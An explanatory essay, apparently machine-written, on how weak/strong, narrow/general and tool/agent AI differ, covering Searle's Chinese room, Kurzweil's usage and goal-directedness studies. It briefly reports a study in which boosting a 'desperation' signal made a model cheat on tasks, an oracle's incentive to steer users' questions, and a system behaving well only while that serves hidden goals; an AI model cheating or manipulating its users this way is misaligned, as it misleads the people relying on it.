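# Weak and strong AI, narrow and general AI, tool and agent AI: three distinctions and how they were merged

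## Three questions about an AI system: mind, breadth and goal pursuit

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use three pairs of terms to classify AI systems or claims about them. Weak and strong AI come from a 1980 paper by the philosopher John Searle. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a useful instrument for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands. Narrow AI does one task or a few, while general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), does a wide range, including tasks it wasn't built for. Tool and agent AI are terms from a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool works out and displays options and leaves a person to act, while an agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Each pair answers a different question, but people often use them as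 if they all answered the same one. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a page from an Aalto University online course, warns students that people sometimes use weak and strong as loose synonyms for narrow and general.

Here is a short argument that depends on the mixture:

1. This system is only weak AI.
2. So it is a tool.
3. So it cannot act against us.

Searle's weak AI is a position about what computers can teach us about minds, so strictly speaking no system is weak AI. The speaker presumably means that the system has no mind. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether the system is a tool, which depends on who does the acting. A driverless taxi carries passengers through traffic whether or not it understands anything. In the last line, "tool" changes meaning again, from a system that only displays options to something like a hammer, which stays where its owner puts it down. "Against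 us" also suggests malice, which requires a mind, but a machine without a mind can still injure people.

### What would count as evidence

The first question is whether the system has a mind, and people disagree even about what would show that it does. Searle asked whether a program could understand, and whether its states could have intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires by which they are about something. Much current work asks instead about consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be the system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) groups theories of consciousness by what one would examine to apply them: behaviour, the computations a system runs, the causal structure of the hardware, features of a living organism such as self-maintenance, or the organism's coupling with its surroundings. The paper lists indicators for each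 level. Those for computation include models of the world and of the system itself, and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to consciousness, since patients with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost wholly paralysed.

The question of breadth is how many kinds of task an AI system can do. Answering it takes a long and varied set of trials, including some far from anything the designers had in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its cameras. They argue that breadth is a matter of degree, because there are indefinitely many possible goals and environments and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them.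 Even humans look narrow if the tasks include detecting electrical fields in water. Any line between narrow and general is therefore a convention, though a usable one, since chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a scale that runs from mastery of a single game, through a family of related tasks, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

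None of these trials tests whether a system has a mind. The "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is among the most cited attempts to grade breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, they hold that an AGI need not be conscious or sentient, because only what a system can do matters, not how it does it.

Does the system act in pursuit of goals? An experimenter can partly test this by changing what the system's actions lead to and watching for a response. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If a mechanic reverses the steering of a driverless car and the control program detects the change and turns the wheel the other way, the program is an agent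 in this sense. A weather model that prints the same forecast whatever people do with it is not. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls this kind of agency functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it implies nothing about experience.

How hard a system pursues a goal is easy to confuse with how good it is at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

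GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ the average result of random choices, and R* the result the model would get if it used its skills to the full, which they estimate from its performance on the separate subtasks. One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks whose heights the model can measure only with error. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the towers it builds average 16 cm. It scores 0.5. A clumsy measurer that does its best scores 1, even though its towers are shorter. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1, often because they did not bother to take enough measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job.

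Scores like this depend on the experimenter knowing which goal to test for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small grid mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The model's path does not show whether it had a second goal or was just distracted. A system may also fail because it lacks skill, and one with other goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. So Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information off a model's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map showing the model's position and the target. They say there is no established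 method yet for attributing goals. The evidence on goal pursuit is therefore better than the evidence on minds, but still incomplete.

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by who carries out the action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions, though both could have the same knowledge. The distinction is less clear for systems that talk. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, is still an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its actions are pieces of text. The usual convention, which is good enough for sorting cases, counts a system as an agent when it carries out the steps between the goal and the result itself.

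### Capability is a fourth property

None of the three questions is about how well a system performs, though "narrow" and "weak" both sound like criticisms of quality. DeepMind's AlphaGo only plays Go, and it does so at a superhuman level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also narrow, and Genewein and colleagues class it as superhuman in its domain.

The Levels of AGI framework rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. In the definitions quoted by *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is the depth of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with humans on a given task, and generality is their breadth, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target threshold. The framework rates AlphaGo as "virtuoso" but narrow, and it put the leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 on the lowest level of general AI, roughly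 on a par with an unskilled person. Chatbots have since improved a great deal, but performance and generality are still separate measures. The framework also grades autonomy separately, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes with approval, so a system does not have to be autonomous to count as general.

Breadth and capability are connected if breadth means the number of tasks on which a system clears a threshold, because raising the threshold can make the same system narrower. A chatbot may be general by the standard of a passable amateur and narrow by the standard of a professional. Two people who disagree about whether a model is general may only have set different thresholds.

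A broad system's capability also varies by task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman skill in some areas with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single area. They think neither a high IQ test score nor a ridiculous mistake settles whether a system has broad ability. Someone worried about harm from a system therefore needs to know how capable it is at the tasks through which the harm would come, which they can't infer from the label "narrow".

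### Eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible answers. The table leaves capability out, since any row could hold a good system or a bad one.

| Has a mind? | Breadth | Acts for a goal? | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Narrow | No | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Exists |
| No | Narrow | Yes | A Waymo driverless car | Exists |
| No | General | No | ChatGPT-3.5, answering questions without tools | Exists |
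| No | General | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operating a computer | Exists |
| Yes | Narrow | No | A machine that feels and does almost nothing | Conceivable |
| Yes | Narrow | Yes | A robot insect that feels and only forages | Conceivable |
| Yes | General | No | An oracle that understands every question and only answers | Conceivable |
| Yes | General | Yes | HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Conceivable |

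Existing systems show that breadth and goal pursuit don't always go together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo car at level 4 of 5 for autonomy but only level 2 for generality, while they rate ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for autonomy and level 3 for generality. They also credit ChatGPT-3.5 with a moderate ability to handle complex goals, since it responds sensibly to complicated requests. Its "no" in the table therefore reflects whether the system itself acts, and would be a "partly" on a finer scale.

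The "yes" rows in the mind column are harder to illustrate. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) gives the example of a "locked-in" brain organoid, a clump of laboratory-grown brain tissue with no way to act, which might be conscious but not very intelligent. It contrasts this with a superintelligent machine that has little or no experience. The feeling machine in the table is an artificial counterpart to the organoid, and no one has shown that such a machine exists.

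The label "exists" in the first four rows is also correct only if these systems have no minds. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for understanding, the table places the chatbot correctly. If he is wrong, the same chatbot might be the oracle that understands every question, even if its answers were no different. Today's systems fill all four combinations of breadth and goal pursuit, but people still dispute whether they have minds and therefore which half of the table they belong in.

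More observation does not settle the dispute, because how strongly an observation counts as evidence depends on which theory of mind is correct. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this with a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with an assessor's confidence in each level of description. Under this model, a human is conscious and a thermostat is not, however the assessor weights the levels. For a large language model, the same favourable reading of the evidence gives a probability of consciousness of about 10% or about 80%, depending on which levels the assessor thinks matter, and a sceptical reading lowers it to 0.5%. The researchers warn against taking these figures as estimates of the true probability, since they stipulated the inputs to show how much the assumptions matter.

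Looking inside the system does not solve this problem. In a 2026 study that Chandaria and colleagues discuss, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions, and used these to locate signals in the model that correspond to those emotions. When they amplified the signal for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on its tasks. But the same signals respond both to a fictional character's plight and to the model's own situation, and a system trained on human writing would learn to represent human emotions whether or not it had any. Chandaria and colleagues think the change in behaviour is suggestive but leave open whether the model has feelings.

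### Distinct properties can still arrive together

Two properties are logically independent when neither implies or excludes the other. Logical independence doesn't determine how often they occur together. For example, height and weight are different properties, but taller people usually weigh more.

On breadth and goal pursuit, Genewein and colleagues grant that high cognitive ability can in theory come without agency. They expect the two to merge in practice because human feedback is slow and expensive, which gives whoever runs a capable system a reason to let it do more between checks. This shift can be quick because the model itself need not change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone connects it to tools. For example, a model that only answers questions may be able to do more once it has a web browser.

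The case that minds and breadth go together rests on animals. The creatures we are most confident are conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible, while sponges and slime moulds rank low on both counts. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that this argument may be circular, since cleverness is part of why we think mammals are conscious, but they point to other evidence, such as shared brain structures and similar responses to anaesthesia. They suggest that the correlation is not a coincidence, because features that many theories tie to consciousness, such as self-models and metacognition, would also help a system handle unfamiliar problems. If so, AI would become a stronger candidate for consciousness as it became broader. They call this the most speculative part of their work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more doubtful that patterns seen in animals apply to an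 intelligence as strange as AI.

How far we can trust a correlation between breadth and goal pursuit depends on what causes it. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect goal pursuit in most general systems that companies sell, but it gives little reason to expect it in a system whose owner has chosen to keep it isolated. The pattern in animals is evidence about AI only if breadth requires the same mechanisms in software as in brains.

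### Testing a step from one property to another

To check an argument that moves from one of these properties to another, a reader can write it out as numbered premises and replace each label with a plain description. If a word changes sense along the way, the argument equivocates, and its conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. Adding a linking premise, a claim that connects the two properties, makes the argument valid. The remaining question is whether that premise is true.

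Applied to the argument about weak AI, the repair looks like this:

1. This system has no mind.
2. A system with no mind leaves all the acting to people.
3. A system that leaves all the acting to people cannot harm them.
4. So this system cannot harm people.

The argument that AI systems without minds can do no harm relies on two weak claims. The first is that mindless systems leave the acting to people. Driverless cars refute this for anyone who agrees that the cars have no minds, and a person who calls things "only weak AI" is unlikely to object to that. The second claim, that a mere adviser cannot do harm, is more plausible but also fails, because a program that suggests a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient through a doctor who trusts it. Genewein and colleagues add that an oracle whose only aim is to predict accurately has an incentive to influence its users, since it will score better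 if they ask questions with predictable answers.

The speaker might say that "weak" meant narrow. The argument would then need the premise that narrow systems leave it to people to act, which the driverless car also refutes. If "weak" meant bad at its job, the argument would need the premise that incompetent systems are harmless, which few people would accept about a driver.

Other steps survive the test. Take this one, which draws on Genewein and colleagues:

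1. This company is building a general system to sell.
2. Companies that sell general systems gain by letting them act with less supervision, and usually do what they gain by.
3. So this system will probably end up acting on its own.

The argument's step from breadth to goal pursuit is legitimate because the premise linking them is explicit and supported by a reason. One could dispute that premise on empirical grounds, for instance by arguing that accidents or regulation will make supervision worth its cost.

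A linking premise can be a universal claim (every general system is an agent) or a tendency (most general systems become agents). A single general chatbot that only answers questions refutes the universal claim but not the tendency. A tendency supports only a probable conclusion about a particular system, so an author who argues for a tendency and then drops the "probably" makes a new mistake. Often several linking premises would repair the same step. The fair choice is the weakest one that is sufficient, and if the author has argued for it elsewhere, a critic should consider that argument before calling the step a confusion.

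## Searle's 1980 paper: weak and strong AI as claims about the mind

By the late 1970s some AI researchers were claiming that their programs understood English sentences. Searle (1980) answered them in *Minds, brains, and programs*, which starts by asking what computer simulations of human thinking can teach psychology and philosophy. Weak AI and strong AI are two answers to that question.

According to weak AI, the computer's main value in the study of the mind is that it gives researchers "a very powerful tool" for stating and testing hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Strong AI also includes the claim that, because the programmed computer has cognitive states, its program is itself the explanation of human thinking, and not only a tool that helps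 psychologists test explanations. Later writers usually leave out this second claim.

Both definitions concern the relation between programs and minds rather than types of machine, so two people can disagree about that relation while looking at the same program on the same computer. A psychologist who runs a simulation of human memory to see whether a theory predicts the mistakes people make needs only weak AI. If her colleague adds that the simulation itself remembers things, he has moved to strong AI, though nothing in the computer has changed. Searle had no objection to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, a name that suits an opinion better than a machine.

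"Strong" refers to how much a person is claiming. In a later *Scientific American* article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle stressed that strong AI is bolder than the claim that a computer might, for all we know, be thinking. Strong AI holds that any system running the right program must be thinking, even one made of beer cans, because thinking is nothing more than running that program. In the same article, he described weak AI as treating computer models of the mind like computer models of the weather or the economy.

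### What Searle meant by "tool"

The word "tool" was therefore in the debate more than thirty years before Karnofsky contrasted tools with agents. Searle meant a research instrument as opposed to a mind, whereas Karnofsky meant a system that leaves action to a person, as opposed to one that acts on its own.

A system can be a tool in Searle's sense but not in Karnofsky's, or the reverse. Suppose a biologist tests a theory of how rats navigate by building a robot that searches a maze for a target and finds a new route when she blocks the old one. The robot is a tool in Searle's sense, since she is using it to study the mind, but an agent in Karnofsky's. Now suppose a computer understood every word of a medical file purely because of its program, and only listed possible treatments. Karnofsky would call it a tool, while for Searle it would be proof that strong AI is true.

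Searle also uses "tools" more loosely, for artefacts in general. He explains that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to talk as if they had beliefs and purposes themselves. An automatic door opens without anyone pressing a button, so even in this looser sense, calling something a tool did not commit Searle to saying that it waits for a person to act.

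Summaries can easily broaden Searle's definition of weak AI, which mentions only the study of minds. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Strong AI and Weak AI*, credits the terms to Searle but describes weak AI as the view that computers are powerful tools for doing "things that humans otherwise do" as well as for studying minds.

### Schank's restaurant stories

Searle's main target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written a program to simulate the way people understand stories. People can answer questions about things a story never states. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers say no. If instead he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they say yes. Schank's program could give the same answers because it held a "script",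 a stored representation of general knowledge about restaurants.

Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories, matching the two halves of Searle's definition. Searle took the word "literally" seriously. He noted that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and he liked how straightforward that claim was. He thought there would be nothing to discuss if they had only meant the sense in which an automatic door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell.

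By current standards Schank's program was narrow, and so were the other programs to which Searle said his argument applied: SHRDLU, which took instructions about a toy world of blocks, and ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. Searle also quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle objected that this would put minds everywhere, and that a science of the mind has to be able to tell minds from thermostats and livers. His opponents were willing to credit very limited machines with mental states, so "strong AI" can't have meant AI with a wide range of abilities.

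### The Chinese room

To test the claims about Schank's program, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, in a language he could not read.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules pick out symbols purely by their shapes.
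3. He receives a third batch and more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in this batch.
4. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

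Searle also imagines that the people outside give him stories and questions in English. To an outsider, his answers in the two languages are equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only which shapes to hand back.

Searle concludes that the Chinese program does not give him any understanding of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so the program doesn't give the computer any understanding either. The details of the program don't matter, because he could follow any set of rules without knowing what the symbols meant. This is his answer to the first claim, that the machine understands. He is more careful about the second. He says he has not shown that programs play no part in explaining human understanding, but complains that nobody has given a reason to believe they do.

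The 1990 article turns the argument into a short derivation:

1. Programs are formal. They manipulate symbols by rules that take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle's argument depends mainly on the third premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig reply that the premise simply denies functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role between input and output. They think the room convinces only people who already doubted that programs could understand. One could just as well ask where the mind is in a collection of brain cells obeying the laws of biochemistry.

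Russell and Norvig make a similar point about another of Searle's comparisons. Searle had remarked that no one expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet, so no one should expect a simulation of a mind to have mental processes. They answer that a computer simulation of addition is addition, and a simulated chess game is a chess game. The underlying disagreement is over whether thinking is more like a storm or more like addition. The Chinese room doesn't settle this, but it does make vivid what someone who believes in strong AI has to accept.

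### Why better or broader performance changes nothing

Searle offers the room as a case against strong AI even though its answers are perfect. He needs them to be perfect because a supporter of strong AI could blame any mistakes on the program and promise a better one. The distinction between weak and strong AI therefore can't be about how well a system performs, and systems don't move from weak to strong as they improve. Searle says he understands French less well than English, and German less well again, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero, the same as his car's.

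Searle's argument also applies to a program that can handle every subject, since such a program would only make the rule book longer. The 1980 room answers questions about stories. In the 1990 version, the people outside can ask in Chinese what Searle's favourite colour is, and the rules lead him to reply that it's blue but that he also likes green a lot. He now passes for a Chinese speaker in ordinary conversation, but he understands no more Chinese than before.

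Searle held that his argument applied to every kind of computer. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought it might work against traditional programs but fail against neural networks, in which many simple units work in parallel. Searle replied by imagining a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and do the jobs of the units. None of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features as a whole, as a brain does though its single neurons do not. Searle granted the possibility but denied that computation would be the reason, since a single man following rules one at a time can carry out any computation that the gym can. Today's language models are neural networks too, so he would presumably have said the same about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that such models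 can write poems and pass professional exams, and raises the question of whether this shows that they understand language. Searle's opponents can say that it does, but his thought experiment already assumed that the room could give faultless answers without understanding Chinese.

People who think flawless answers prove understanding need a further premise, roughly that anything which behaves as if it understands does understand. Searle rejected this premise and blamed it for much of the appeal of strong AI. He called it a leftover of behaviourism, the approach in psychology that studies only what can be observed from outside, and gave as his example the Turing test, which a computer passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Even if he was wrong to reject the premise, and good performance can be evidence of a mind, "strong AI" would still be a claim about the mind.

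### The systems reply

Searle tried the argument out on AI researchers before he published it, and he named their replies after the places where he heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, grants that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that he is only one part of a larger system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand.

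Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. The man now contains the whole system, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that he then contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program, and whether those are enough is the question in dispute. If they were enough, he adds, we might have to say that the stomach understands things, since it too can be described as processing information.

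Russell and Norvig argue that memorising the program only moves it from paper into a head. They compare asking whether the man understands Chinese to asking whether a computer's central processor can take cube roots, which only the whole computer can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that supports a similar view. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. None of them understands English, and all of them would find it implausible that together they produce someone who does. They would be wrong, so the man's own sense that nothing in him understands Chinese may also be unreliable.

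Cole's case damages Searle's reply, because defenders of the systems reply reject the step from "he doesn't understand" to "nothing in him understands." But Searle is right that his critics haven't shown that the system does understand. They agree with him about everything the room does and disagree only about whether it has a mind.

### The robot reply

The robot reply came from Yale, Schank's own university. The proposal was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera for seeing and arms and legs for acting. The program would make the robot perceive, walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. According to the reply, this robot would have genuine understanding and other mental states, unlike Schank's program. The reply was the first in the debate over the room to connect mind with agency. On this view, a program can get a mind by perceiving and acting in the world, which a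 program that only answers questions cannot do.

Searle first responds that his critics have conceded the main point without noticing. Strong AI is the claim that the right program is enough for a mind, so anyone who adds a camera and limbs because the program needs a connection to the world has admitted that the program is not enough.

Searle then repeats the thought experiment with himself in the robot in place of the computer. He still only matches shapes, following rules for which Chinese symbols to send out when others come in. He doesn't know that there is a robot, that some of the incoming symbols come from its camera, or that some of those he sends out drive the motors in its arms and legs. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

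Searle does not deny that the robot would walk or hammer nails, but he describes it as a machine that does these things without a mind. If the program would also change the robot's movements when their effects changed, the robot would be an agent as Kenton and colleagues define the term, since their definition requires only this kind of adaptation. For Searle, though, desires and intentions are intentional states, so a robot without intentional states wants nothing. The robot can therefore pursue goals in the sense of steering towards a result without having goals in the sense of wanting something. To infer from Searle's conclusion that the robot won't pursue anything is to confuse these two senses, a mistake that matters for the 2014 review in which he took up the dangers of AI.

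Searle grants that machines can think. He says that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think as well. Something made of quite different materials might also think, but he regards this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs a certain program. In his view, we can learn little about thinking from strong AI because it is about programs, and "programs are not machines". Most people today would call a thinking machine that copied the brain's causal powers a strong AI, but Searle would say that it thinks and that strong AI, as a claim about programs, is still false.

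### From claims to hypotheses to machines

Russell and Norvig word the two positions differently in their chapter. The "weak AI hypothesis" is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI hypothesis" is that machines that do so are actually thinking. This wording spread through teaching, and people often attribute it to Searle. The web essay *Against Strong AI*, for example, credits him with both "hypotheses", although his 1980 definitions don't call either position a hypothesis.

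The new version of strong AI is still about the mind, though it leaves out the claim that programs explain human thinking. The new version of weak AI has a different subject. Searle used the term for the view that computers are useful for studying the mind, which hardly anyone would dispute, whereas the weak AI hypothesis is that machines can behave intelligently. Russell and Norvig spend many pages defending this hypothesis against critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no set of rules could capture human skill. Searle takes it for granted in his thought experiment, where he imagines a program whose answers match a native speaker's.

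Russell and Norvig also report that most AI researchers assume the weak hypothesis and don't care about the strong one. As long as a program works, these researchers don't mind whether people call it real intelligence or a simulation, so the word "strong" has little use in engineering. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "Weak AI" and "Strong AI" to head the sections on whether machines can act intelligently and whether they can really think. The fourth edition's table of contents, as listed by the library of NED University, drops both labels and uses the headings "The Limits of AI" and "Can Machines Really Think?"

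Other writers departed further from Searle's definitions. An Open University course text credits him with the terms but presents them as two aims in building systems. The book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats them as research projects, and two papers, *Conscious AI* (2021) and *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), use them for the machines themselves.

| Text | Weak AI | Strong AI | What the terms name |
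|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind | The right program gives a computer a mind and explains ours | Positions |
| *Philosophical Foundations* | Machines could act as if they were intelligent | Machines that do so are really thinking | Hypotheses |
| The Open University | Build intelligent behaviour, probably narrow in range | Copy mental processes faithfully | Aims |
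| *Making AI Intelligible* | Create the appearance of thinking | Create "thinking agents" | Research projects |
| *Conscious AI* | Machines that appear to have every human cognitive ability | Machines that really have them, and are conscious | Machines |
| *Toward the Starting Line* | Systems that solve specific problems | Systems with human-like flexibility, also called AGI | Machines |

The last two rows contradict each other. Imagine a machine that can do everything a person can do but has no inner life. *Conscious AI* classes it as weak, because it only appears to have human abilities. *Toward the Starting Line* classes it as strong, in the later use of the word, provided that behaving flexibly and creatively counts as really being flexible and creative. The word "agents" in *Making AI Intelligible* is also new, since Searle's definitions don't mention acting. It probably means no more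 than beings that think, but a reader who knows the term from AI will picture a system that acts in the world.

Searle's sense is still in use. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) quotes his definitions, though it says strong AI "seeks" to realise mental states in computers, which is closer to a project than a claim.

Using "weak AI" to describe machines rather than a claim probably helped "weak" come to mean "narrow". Once weak AI meant machines that behave intelligently, people could point to examples, and for decades every example was specialised: a chess program, a medical adviser, a credit-card fraud detector. The Open University defines weak AI as a practical programme to build systems that behave intelligently, and in the next sentence adds that such systems are likely to be narrow. That was a fair description of the systems of the time, but Searle did not define weak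 AI by its range. Once "weak" referred to specialised systems, "strong" could refer to a machine that could do everything, which is how the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using it by 2005.

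## Kurzweil and the founders of AGI, 2005 to 2007: strong AI comes to mean broad AI

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicts that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will remake human life by the middle of the century. He heads the part on robotics "Robotics: Strong AI" and defines the term there as "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence". A few pages later he describes one strong AI giving rise to many, which then study and improve their own design. Kurzweil uses "strong AI" for a kind of machine, whereas Searle used it for the view that the right program is enough for a mind.

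Kurzweil doesn't keep strictly to his definition. He argues that strong AI would imply superhuman AI, which would be an empty remark if strong AI were superhuman by definition. He also dates strong AI to around 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test, which he compares to matching an average, educated person. So his working sense is a machine with the full range of human abilities at about the human level. He predicts that such a machine would go on to surpass people because machines can copy what they have learned to one another, pool their computing power, remember exactly and always work at their best. A machine could also combine skills that different people have mastered, such as composing and transistor design, each at its peak.

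Kurzweil doesn't expect this to happen overnight. He thinks a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with the design of the brain in front of them, whereas a hundred trained scientists and engineers might. A machine that could pass for an average person therefore wouldn't set off a runaway improvement by itself, and he places the great expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

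### Narrow AI as specialised and often superhuman

Searle contrasted strong AI with weak AI, but Kurzweil contrasts it with narrow AI. Narrow AI performs a specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". One of his examples is MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections and recommended treatments. In 1979 a panel of experts rated it as good as or better than all the human doctors they compared it with. Since "narrow" meant specialised, "strong", as its opposite, came to mean broad.

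Kurzweil expects narrow AI to turn into strong AI in this later sense by becoming "less narrow", as engineers combine methods and programs handle a wider range of tasks. He illustrates this with a cartoon he designed for an earlier book, in which a man representing the human race writes signs naming things only people can do. The signs for master chess, improvised jazz and recognising faces are already on the floor, because machines can do these things. Those still on the wall include driving cars, cleaning a house, reviewing a movie, holding a press conference and translating speech. Kurzweil writes that the era of strong AI will have started once the signs about language come down. None of the signs was about having a mind, and people still disagree about whether language models have minds, though these models now review films and translate speech.

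He also moves from intelligence to action. He disagrees with people who emphasise robotics because they think intelligence needs a body to affect the world. "Intelligence will inherently find a way to influence the world," he writes, and it will make its own body if it needs one. The word "inherently" makes this a universal claim, which links capability to goal pursuit. A weaker version is plausible, since a very capable system gains influence when people follow its advice, even if it does nothing else. But "find a way" suggests that the system is looking for one, which his definition of strong AI doesn't require. His joke about narrow AI also mentions intelligence but not the goals that a conspiracy would require. If every AI system stopped working, he writes, the economy would grind to a halt, but the systems aren't yet smart enough to organise such a conspiracy.

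### Kurzweil's answer to Searle

Later in the book, Kurzweil answers his critics, including Searle. He reprints a passage from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that introduces the Chinese room as the best-known argument against strong AI, so his readers met the term in both senses. Kurzweil doesn't remark on this in his reply. He even describes himself, with some irony, as one of the strong-AI "reductionists" whom Searle's admirers want to resist, and there the term has to refer to people who hold a view.

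Kurzweil's main objection is that Searle's story contradicts itself. Searle supposes that the room answers questions convincingly but understands nothing, whereas Kurzweil thinks a competent questioner would soon expose anything that lacked understanding. A program that could survive the questioning would have to be about as complex as a human brain, and a man working through it by hand would need millions of years. To show how much complexity Searle's story hides, Kurzweil imagines a room containing a mechanical typewriter with Chinese symbols on its keys, modified so that when someone types in a question, it types out the answer. An ordinary typewriter obviously could not do this. Its linkages would have to be as complex as a brain, and then, he thinks, it would no longer be obvious that nothing in the room understood Chinese.

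Kurzweil assumes that anything able to answer any question convincingly must understand, but he doesn't assume that it must also be conscious. In a letter to Searle, he pointed out that we can measure whether something gives off carbon dioxide, but we can't measure whether it is conscious and can only make more or less persuasive arguments. He thinks a machine that could do what Searle's Chinese room does would at least seem conscious, and he leaves open whether it would be.

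The premise may explain why the change of meaning didn't trouble Kurzweil. If every machine with a human command of language understands, then a machine that is strong in the later sense also has the understanding that Searle's opponents claimed for their programs, and the two senses would apply to much the same machines. But Searle wrote the Chinese room argument to refute that premise, so anyone who treats the two senses as one is siding with Kurzweil against him.

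Kurzweil expects engineers to reach strong AI by working out how each region of the brain operates and building machines on the same principles. He borrows Searle's distinction to say that he wants to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them. Searle agreed that a machine with those powers would think, but the two disagree about which machines would have them. Kurzweil thinks a digital computer can reproduce the relevant processes to any level of precision, while Searle thought the result would still be a simulation, however precise.

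### How AGI got its name

A small group of researchers who wanted to build broad systems soon adopted Kurzweil's word "narrow". Goertzel (2007), one of the group's leaders, said in a talk that he thought he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books. He didn't say which, so it may have been a book earlier than *The Singularity Is Near*.

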